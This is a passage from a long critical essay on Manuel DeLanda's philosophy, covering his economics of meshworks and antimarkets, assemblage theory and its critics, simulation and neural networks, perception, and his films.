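DeLanda's main modern example is a comparison of two American computer districts, drawn from AnnaLee Saxenian's 1994 study. Along Route 128 outside Boston, a few large companies made most of their own components, guarded their secrets and expected engineers to stay for life. In Silicon Valley, many specialized firms bought from one another, and engineers changed jobs often, taking their know-how with them. When smaller machines displaced the minicomputer in the 1980s, the Boston companies were slow to adapt, while the Californian network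 regrouped around new products. DeLanda attributes the Boston companies' advantage to economies of scale and the Californian firms' advantage to economies of agglomeration, which come from having many skilled people close together. He told Switch that Emilia-Romagna, an Italian region of small firms competing on design, had grown in the same way. It developed through experiment over about thirty years, he said, with help from local governments but no overall plan.

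Silicon Valley's later history complicates the case, since its network produced some of the largest companies in the world. Meshworks can evidently produce antimarkets, so a policy of favouring meshworks would also need a way to keep them as meshworks.

### The quarrel over capitalism

In the 2003 interview *1000 Years of War*, DeLanda complained that Deleuze and Guattari quote Braudel on one page and on the next define capitalism as a "market economy", a definition Braudel had shown to be false. He suspected they had read only the first of Braudel's three volumes. John Protevi, a Deleuze scholar at Louisiana State University, granted that they had overlooked Braudel's distinction between markets and antimarkets but thought their argument did not depend on it. Like Marx, they look for capitalism in production, where owners of capital meet people who have only their labour to sell. An employer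 can force bad terms on those people by threatening to cut off the wages they live on, whether the firm sells its goods in a market or an antimarket.

DeLanda replied that production is divided in the same way. He said the threat works only when starting a business takes more capital than workers can raise and the work is so routine that anyone can replace them. In a network of small firms, skilled workers can bargain or start their own businesses, and he thought using "capitalism" for both cases hides the difference. In *1000 Years of War*, he is willing to give up the word "antimarket" because it suggests that only exchange matters. His reply fits software engineers better than garment workers. A sewing workshop needs little capital and employs few people, yet its owner can still dictate wages, often because a large retailer dictates the workshop's prices.

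DeLanda called Marxism "Deleuze and Guattari's little Oedipus", a familiar bit of territory to come home to after a wild day. He predicted that any social intervention based on it would fail, and urged the left to build a new political economy from the work of Max Weber, Thorstein Veblen, John Kenneth Galbraith and Braudel. He favored decentralization but judged issues case by case, opposing patents on genes but not on the proteins that genes produce.

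When another interviewer, Casper Bruun Jensen, asked how anyone could act on his analysis, DeLanda compared centralization to phosphorus, which enriches soil in small amounts but poisons it in large ones. He said the threshold varies with the soil, so people have to find it by experiment. This is sensible advice, but DeLanda did not explain how a society could tell that it had passed the threshold, as a farmer can when a crop fails.

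### The soap bubble and the salt crystal

In *Intensive Science and Virtual Philosophy* (2002), DeLanda set out the theory of matter behind the histories. He reconstructed Deleuze as a realist, someone who believes the world exists and has its structure independently of human minds and language. Many readers had taken Deleuze for a postmodernist who held that language makes the world. Protevi (2002), in *Review of Manuel DeLanda, Intensive Science & Virtual Philosophy*, welcomed the result as "an important event in Deleuze scholarship".

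DeLanda argued against both essentialism and linguistic relativism. Essentialists explain a thing's shape by an ideal form, such as the perfect sphere, that matter receives from outside. Linguistic relativists say that people use words to cut an amorphous world into shapes. DeLanda told Switch that both make the same mistake of treating matter as inert and bringing the form in from elsewhere.

A soap bubble becomes spherical without needing an ideal sphere as a model. The energy of a soap film is proportional to its area, so the film shrinks to the smallest area that can enclose the air inside. A sphere holding one litre has a surface of about 484 square centimetres, compared with 600 for a cube of the same volume. A film that starts in another shape therefore pulls itself into a sphere, even though each patch responds only to the forces next to it.

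A crystal of table salt also settles where its energy is lowest, but its energy lies in the bonds between sodium and chlorine. The energy of a soap film doesn't depend on which way its surface faces, whereas some faces of a salt crystal take less energy to form than others because of how the atoms stack. These low-energy faces meet at right angles, so the crystal is a cube.

Although the bubble and the crystal have different shapes, both form by minimizing energy. The process can be pictured as a landscape in which every point is a shape the material could take and the height of the ground is the energy of that shape. Each material rolls downhill to a single lowest point. DeLanda says that the bubble and the crystal are both actualizations of this same point, and that such points belong to what Deleuze calls the virtual, the real but unexercised structure of possibilities that guides how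 things form. Castillo Villapudua and Ayala-Colqui (2025), in *Ensamblajes revolucionarios en Manuel De Landa*, explain how the virtual differs from the possible. A possible bubble would look just like a real one and lack only existence, whereas the virtual resembles none of the things that come out of it, which is how one point can yield both a ball and a cube.

The example shows that a bubble's shape can be explained without an ideal sphere, but whether it establishes the virtual is less certain. A marble in a bowl also has a single lowest point, so the bubble and the crystal have very little in common, and the interesting difference between them comes from soap and salt. A sceptic could accept all the physics and say that the lowest point is simply a fact about how these molecules behave. DeLanda's best answer is that the same few patterns, including cycles and resting points, appear in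 models of unrelated mechanisms. In 2003 he said cautiously that this "may be evidence" of a deeper likeness.

The American philosopher Don Ihde doubted that anyone could escape the human standpoint. He told DeLanda that even the most rigorous scientific claim has to reach people through language or visible images, and that self-organization might be just as metaphysical as the ideas it replaces. DeLanda asked why the human scale should decide what exists, and why anyone should believe in the Mississippi but not in oxygen. Drawing on his experience as a filmmaker, he argued that filming a flower bud at one frame an hour, or a bullet at high speed, reveals events that nobody can watch in real time. Ihde answered that film does this by translating those events into something people can see. Both were right, because Ihde was describing how people learn that the flower moves, while DeLanda was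 arguing that it moves even when no camera is there.

Jensen also raised the problem that DeLanda had picked out the mathematics and physics from a philosopher who wrote at length on Kafka, Proust and the cinema. DeLanda agreed that his reading was "highly selective", but defended starting with the science because readers who know how Deleuze's world works can better understand his remarks on art. For example, Deleuze's claim that remembering is a leap into a virtual past requires such a past to exist. This defence depends on the assumption that the scientific passages contain the theory and the literary ones only apply it. A reader who started with Proust might draw a different theory from the same books, and DeLanda's only reason for giving his starting point priority was the clarity of the result.

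### Assemblages

In *A New Philosophy of Society* (2006), DeLanda treats social wholes as assemblages, whose parts can leave and join other wholes. Many sociologists had instead compared society to an organism whose parts are what they are only because of their place in the whole. DeLanda calls the links between an assemblage's parts relations of exteriority, and borrows Deleuze's formula that "a relation may change without the terms changing".

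When a hospital dismisses a surgeon and another hires her, the employment relation ends, but she is the same person with the same skills, and the first hospital goes on treating patients. The hospital also has properties that none of its staff has. It can hold a licence, run up debts and outlive everyone who works there, and its rules limit what a surgeon may do. DeLanda describes such a whole along several dimensions. Buildings and bodies play a material role, while white coats and a confident tone of voice play an expressive one by displaying authority. Shared training and locked doors sharpen the hospital's boundary, a process DeLanda calls territorialization. Video consultations blur that boundary. Written rules add coding, which fixes the hospital's identity further.

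The organs of a body seem to contradict the theory, because a heart cannot simply leave and function elsewhere. DeLanda answers, in a passage that Enns quotes, that the links between organs are "only contingently obligatory" because they result from a long evolution together. Transplants support him, but his own economics is harder to reconcile with the theory. He says that centralized firms deskill workers who spend their days following commands, which means the relation changes the workers. The formula holds only because Deleuze wrote "may". Some relations do change their terms, and it takes research to find out which.

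DeLanda also added levels to the theory. In a lecture abstract, *A Comparison of Deleuze's Assemblage Theory and the New Materialist Approach*, DeLanda (2017) says that Deleuze and Guattari worked with only individuals, groups and societies. He added communities, organizations, industrial networks, cities and regions, and treated each as an individual with its own history and causal powers. He removed "society as a whole", and told Protevi that this was the part of his reconstruction he was least sure Deleuze would accept. Protevi had pointed out that the levels start with adults and leave out childhood. DeLanda conceded the gap and promised to return to it.

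### The critics, and the restatement of 2016

Steven Shaviro, a cultural theorist, reviewed the book on his blog, The Pinocchio Theory, and regretted that it lacked what he called Deleuze's "poeticism". His review helped make Wise (2007) wary of the chapters that apply the theory to social problems. Shaviro later turned to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who held that a thing is made of its relations with other things. On that view, a surgeon who changes hospitals is not quite the same surgeon afterwards.

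Buchanan (2014), in *Assemblage Theory and Schizoanalysis*, argued that DeLanda and the followers of Bruno Latour's actor-network theory had misread and reduced the concept of the assemblage. For Deleuze and Guattari, desire produces flows, and an assemblage is an apparatus that captures them. Buchanan says that readers who forget the flows end up with "some kind of self-contained, self-powering, combination of things". He would ask what labour, money and fear of death the hospital captures, and why people want it to. His is the stronger account of what Deleuze and Guattari meant, since *Anti-Oedipus* is a book about desire. DeLanda's 1981 programme notes, which describe flows crossing the "wet body" of cinema, are closer to it than his 2006 book is. But DeLanda had told readers who doubted that the theory was Deleuze's to call it "assemblage theory 2.0", and it could still be a good theory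 of hospitals even if it misreads Deleuze and Guattari.

*Assemblage Theory* (2016) restates the position. According to Books from Scotland, Deleuze considered the concept one of his most important but never developed it consistently, which DeLanda set out to do. The philosopher Daniel Little, in *A new exposition of assemblage theory* (2016), notes that DeLanda opens by complaining that the English word "assemblage" captures less than the French *agencement*, which means both the act of fitting parts together and the result. DeLanda's main change is to simplify the theory. Deleuze and Guattari opposed assemblages to rigid strata, but he treats coding and territorialization as matters of degree, so that a rigid stratum is just an assemblage with a high degree of both. Ball, reviewing the book, stresses that every assemblage is a unique individual with a history, and that its parts, unlike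 those in Latour's account, exist independently of their connections.

Castillo Villapudua and Ayala-Colqui ask what politics follows from DeLanda's philosophy. They replace the single Revolution with "revolutionary assemblages" that grow from the bottom up, such as neighbours who organize through a WhatsApp group, or lecturers who resist managers running their university like a factory. These groups form alliances without giving up their separate identities, and phones, food and the weather count as participants. This suits DeLanda's dislike of grand abstractions. But Castillo Villapudua and Ayala-Colqui also use his account of armies, with their horses, bows and swords, as an example of assemblages of power, and the concept applies equally to armies and protests. An assemblage becomes revolutionary through the aims of the people in it. The article also calls his philosophy posthuman, a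 word that DeLanda told Ihde he had always thought "very silly" and had never used.

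## Simulation, neural networks, perception and a return to film, since 2007

DeLanda's view of artificial intelligence changed little after the early 1990s. He set it out in "Virtual Environments and the Emergence of Synthetic Reason" (1993), an essay on what scientists can learn by building artificial worlds inside computers. In symbolic AI, programmers write symbols and the rules for manipulating them. When logic alone failed to produce intelligent behaviour, they built expert systems. In connectionist AI, engineers link many simple processing units into a neural network. Each unit has only a level of activation, which excites or inhibits other units through connections of varying strength. Training adjusts those strengths until the network gives the right responses, without anyone having to write rules.

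DeLanda preferred connectionism to symbolic AI, partly because symbolic programs did well at chess and proving theorems, abilities that appeared late in evolution, but badly at recognising faces and controlling movement, which animals could do long before. He also thought a neural network's internal states were more plausibly about something than a program's symbols were. The symbols relate only to one another, whereas a network's states form in response to its input. Those states would be about things in the world if the network had senses and limbs, which the networks of 1993 generally lacked.

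The essay's best example of building from the bottom up is a tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, which involved no neural network. He invited people to submit programs for a repeated game in which each of two players cooperates or betrays. Each player got three points if both cooperated and one if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, the betrayer got five and the other got none. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Over 200 rounds it loses to a constant betrayer by 199 points to 204, but two copies of it earn 600 each, while two constant betrayers earn 200 each. It won on total points without outscoring any opponent in their individual game. DeLanda thought the simulation had supplied an intuition that decades of analysis had blocked. But he exaggerated how much it had been blocked when he wrote that most of the entries were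 betrayers, since eight of the fourteen never betrayed first.

In November 2007 he returned to the subject in a lecture at the Penn Museum in Philadelphia, *Origins of Artificial Intelligence* (2007). According to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Prof discusses future of artificial intelligence* (2007), he said that giving a machine rules extracted from experts "did not make the robot the actual thinker". He called induction, the step from particular cases to a general conclusion, the field's holy grail, and said that no one had mechanised it yet. This was stricter than his essay, which had credited networks with simple inductive inferences. Three months later he lectured at SCI-Arc, an architecture school in Los Angeles. According to the school's summary, *Manuel de Landa* (2008), he traced symbolic AI to Immanuel Kant and the view that language gives form to the world, and connectionism to David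 Hume and the view that practice does. He argued that networks offer a model of know-how, or thinking without symbols.

DeLanda was right to back neural networks, which now dominate AI, but his reasons have held up unevenly. Language models write grammatical sentences although nobody programmed grammar into them, which supports his 1993 claim that rule-following can emerge in a system without explicit rules. But they learned mostly from text, without the senses and limbs he expected would connect a network to the world.

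### A storm built from boxes of air

In *Philosophy and Simulation* (2011), DeLanda extended this preference for building upwards to the whole of nature. He argued against early twentieth-century philosophers who thought people could not explain emergent properties and should accept them with "natural piety". DeLanda replied that explaining a property does not abolish it. Water, for example, puts out a fire although hydrogen and oxygen both feed it, and it still does so after a chemist has explained how.

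The book moves from thunderstorms and cellular automata through the chemistry of the early Earth, bacteria, insects, mammals and primates to Stone Age trade, language and the first states. DeLanda presents these as layers that accumulated by accident and still act on one another, as when a drug alters someone's experience, rather than as stages of progress. At most levels he looks for a gradient, a difference in intensity that can drive a process.

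In a thunderstorm, the gradient is in temperature. Air over a warm sea picks up heat and moisture and rises. As it rises it cools, and its vapour condenses into droplets that form a small cloud. Without condensation, the air would soon turn sideways and sink, completing a loop called a convection cell. But vapour holds more energy than liquid water, and condensation releases the surplus as heat. The heat makes the air buoyant again, so it climbs further and more vapour condenses, until the cloud becomes a tall pillar. At the top the cloud spreads into a flat anvil, and the strongest part of the updraft pushes through to form a dome. Meanwhile, the drops and ice crystals grow until they are too heavy for the updraft to hold. They fall as rain and hail, drag air down with them and eventually destroy the storm.

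Meteorologists simulated such a storm by dividing the air into boxes a kilometre wide and half a kilometre high. For each box, the computer solved eighteenth-century equations for the flow of air and equations for water changing between vapour, liquid and ice. The starting values came from measurements of wind, temperature and humidity in a place where a real storm had developed. The computer then used each set of results as the starting point for the next moment. The simulation produced a pillar, an anvil, a dome and a line of flanking clouds, although nobody had programmed these shapes into it.

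The modellers ignored the Earth's rotation and the motions of individual molecules, and they added the friction between sea and air as a small external disturbance. For DeLanda, their success shows that nature has levels that scientists can study separately. Many different arrangements of molecules give the same temperature, so a model of a storm can use the temperature and ignore the arrangement.

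He then asked why equations should behave like a storm at all. He began by comparing convection cells with chemical clocks. Convection cells move matter in circles and chemical clocks produce different molecules by turns, yet both return to their old rhythm after a disturbance. A frictionless pendulum does not, because a push permanently changes its swing. DeLanda concluded, much as he had about the soap bubble and the salt crystal, that convection cells and chemical clocks share an attractor, and that a full explanation needs this shared structure as well as the two mechanisms. Mathematicians can study such structures without knowing what the quantities stand for. They have proved, for example, that a smoothly changing system needs at least three variables to behave chaotically. In his view, a model works when its space of possible solutions overlaps with the space of possible states of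 the thing modelled.

The storm is a weak example for this argument because the modellers had already put the relevant physics into the computer, as equations for how mass, momentum and energy behave in moving air. It is impressive that a pillar and an anvil follow from those equations, but there is little mystery in equations about air reproducing what air does. The likeness between convection and chemical clocks is better evidence, because nobody built it in.

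### Networks that learn faces

The chapters on animals use neural networks to show how a creature without language could sort its experience. The simplest networks, called perceptrons, connect a layer of input units directly to a layer of output units, and they cannot learn some simple patterns. For example, an animal might get a shock after a light or a sound alone, but never after both together. For an output unit to respond to either signal alone, each connection must be strong enough to exceed the unit's threshold. The two connections together then exceed it too, so the unit also responds when both signals arrive.

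An extra layer solves the problem. If each signal contributes 1 and the threshold is 0.5, a hidden unit that activates only when both signals are present can subtract 2, so the total is 1 for either signal alone and 0 for both. Engineers took years to find a good way to train such layers. The method DeLanda describes, back-propagation, measures the error in the output and sends it backwards through the network to adjust the connections.

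His main example is a network that recognises photographs of faces. It had a 64-by-64 grid of input units, 80 hidden units and eight output units, which indicated whether the picture showed a face, whether the face was male or female, and whose it was. Researchers trained it on pictures of eleven people and of other objects. It then identified new photographs of the same people almost without error, even with a fifth of the face covered. Training had divided the possible patterns of activity in the hidden units into regions, first separating faces from other objects, then men from women, then one individual from another. Similar faces produced neighbouring patterns. DeLanda compared this with experiments in which pigeons learned to pick out slides containing people from more than a thousand pictures, and argued that a category can exist in a brain without a word for it.

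DeLanda acknowledged that these networks differ from animals. Back-propagation has no known anatomical counterpart in the brain. A person also chose the training pictures and supplied the right answers, and a careless or helpful choice can make a task easier than it would be in nature. His remedy was to give simulated creatures bodies and let them learn by looking for food. In one such program, the creatures predicted where food would be and corrected their networks when they were wrong. This reduces the trainer's influence but does not remove it, because people still designed the food, the space and the body.

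A simulation can therefore prove that certain ingredients are enough to produce a result, but not that they produced it in nature. The face network shows one way a pigeon might recognise a person, but only experiments on pigeons can establish whether they do it that way. A successful simulation also doesn't settle whether the virtual is real.

Yuk Hui (2011), a philosopher of technology, complained in *The Plane of Obscurity* that DeLanda had examined the status of emergence but not that of computer simulations. He compared DeLanda to a short-sighted man who forgets he is looking through glasses. He also asked whether there are emergent phenomena that no computer could simulate, and objected that the chapter on language made logical form look like language's ultimate goal. The complaint about simulations is too sweeping, because DeLanda does discuss why models work and where trainers bias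 them. But it fits the language chapter, where a program that handles only recombinable symbols will naturally show language developing towards them.

Martin Neumann, who reviewed the book for a journal of social simulation, made the more practical complaint that DeLanda treated simulations as laboratories without mentioning that philosophers dispute the comparison, and that many of the book's models dated from the mid-1990s. He still recommended the book, but withheld judgement on its realism until he had seen a scholarly discussion. The age of the models matters most in the social chapters. Neumann mentions gradients of solidarity among primates and of legitimacy in early states. Thermometers can measure the temperature gradient in a storm, but no agreed instrument measures legitimacy, so the term "gradient" is much less informative when applied to it.

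### Chemistry, realism and seeing

In *Philosophical Chemistry* (2015), DeLanda gave instruments more of the attention that Hui had found lacking. He treated a scientific field as a set of phenomena, a community of researchers, and the instruments and techniques that connect them, and he tracked what chemists agreed on by comparing textbooks written about fifty years apart. He found that fields divide and combine, and that no single method or overall theory governs them. *The Rise of Realism* (2017) is a dialogue with the American philosopher Graham Harman. Both men are realists, but Harman rejects materialism because he thinks it reduces objects to what they are made of. He holds that an object always exceeds anything people can know about it. DeLanda is a materialist who explains a thing's identity by the process that produced it, and he trusts science to discover some of its real properties,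 though incompletely.

*Materialist Phenomenology* (2021) applies his realism to sight. Phenomenologists describe experience as it appears to the person having it, and often set aside what lies behind it. DeLanda wanted to keep the experience and explain it materially. He divided the work of seeing among the world, the body, the brain and the mind, drawing on neuroscience, robotics and ecological psychology, which studies perception in animals that move and act.

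A sheet of white paper illustrates the division. The paper reflects most of the light that reaches it, which is a fact about the world. The body changes the view as the reader's eyes and head move. The brain compares the light from the page with the light from its surroundings, so the page still looks white under a yellow lamp. The reader experiences a stable white page and may decide to write on it. DeLanda holds that this experience emerges from material processes, so it requires no mind apart from matter, and that it has effects of its own, so it should not be dismissed as an illusion.

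Neural networks help explain the brain's part in perception. If seeing required a picture inside the head, someone in there would have to look at it, and that viewer would need a picture too. A trained network avoids this regress because it stores no pictures, only connection strengths that recreate a pattern of activity when a suitable input arrives. In the 2011 book, DeLanda had already described these patterns as closer to a hologram than to a photograph, since each is spread across all the hidden units.

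But the face network also shows the limit of this explanation, since it sorts faces and presumably sees nothing. Giving it a body and a world to act in would let its states represent more, which would help explain why an experience has one content rather than another. That wouldn't obviously explain why there is any experience at all, and calling experience emergent doesn't explain it either.

### The films restored, and new ones

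DeLanda's films regained attention while he was publishing on simulation. Andrew Lampert and John Klacsmann, archivists at Anthology Film Archives, restored them and made digital transfers. Screen Slate dates this work to 2011, but Artists Space dates the restoration to the mid-2000s. The archivists probably worked in stages, since Halter was already writing about the restored films in March 2011. Halter thought the films were closer to DeLanda's philosophy than they seemed, because both explore the permutations of a structure.

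DeLanda began making moving images again with *Molecular Populations* (2012), his first digital work. Its title is a phrase he uses repeatedly in the storm chapter of *Philosophy and Simulation*. In an interview that Enns quotes, he said he returned because a desktop computer had become a full post-production house and a mobile phone a high-resolution camera. He could now make the visual effects he had dreamed of in the early 1980s without paying the "ridiculous fees" that studios had then charged for editing and sound mixing.

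By 2021 he had made at least seventeen digital films. In the summer of 2022 Artists Space showed them in its downstairs screening room as part of *Attention Line*, an exhibition of eleven artists. The program also included seven of his early films and the two videos he made with Joan Braderman. On 2 July DeLanda introduced three of the early films on 16mm, gave a lecture and talked with Lampert. In its announcement, the gallery claimed that the new videos "pick up where he left off". Screen Slate's critic admired the early work but admitted to not knowing what to make of the new videos.

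Screen Slate also reported that DeLanda was soon to return to Mexico after forty-six years in New York, and that this might be his last appearance in the city. His current post is hard to establish because the faculty listings usually cited for him, at Princeton, Pennsylvania and Pratt, date from about 2016, well before the reported move. Biographies still list him as holding the Gilles Deleuze Chair at the European Graduate School, which teaches in short residential sessions and doesn't require him to live nearby.

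### Assemblages of data and users

Other writers have begun to apply DeLanda's social theory to AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Interactive Measurements, and Assemblage Theory*, an essay in the newsletter Realizable by an engineering professor who works on control theory, grew out of a talk at a New York University conference on AI and culture. It warns against treating "the culture" or "the artificial intelligence" as a single self-contained thing, and proposes studying assemblages of datasets, users, interfaces and institutions instead. In these assemblages, data centres and people play mainly material roles, while code, laws and a model's connection strengths play mainly expressive ones.

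A company can move a trained model from a chatbot to a hiring system, where the same connection strengths will have different effects. An investigator who examined only the model would miss the difference. The essay therefore discusses who decides what such a system measures and what happens to the measurements.

The essay borrows loosely from DeLanda in places. For DeLanda, coding fixes a whole's identity through rules. In the essay, it means compressing data into a process that can generate more data, which describes machine learning well but is a different idea. The essay also uses Alfred North Whitehead to support the view that parts are independent of their relations, although Steven Shaviro had turned to Whitehead for nearly the opposite view. Its author dismisses what he calls the "original sin" view of technology in both AI ethics and AI safety, but assemblage theory gives him no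 grounds for this because it describes how a system holds together without settling whether it is dangerous.
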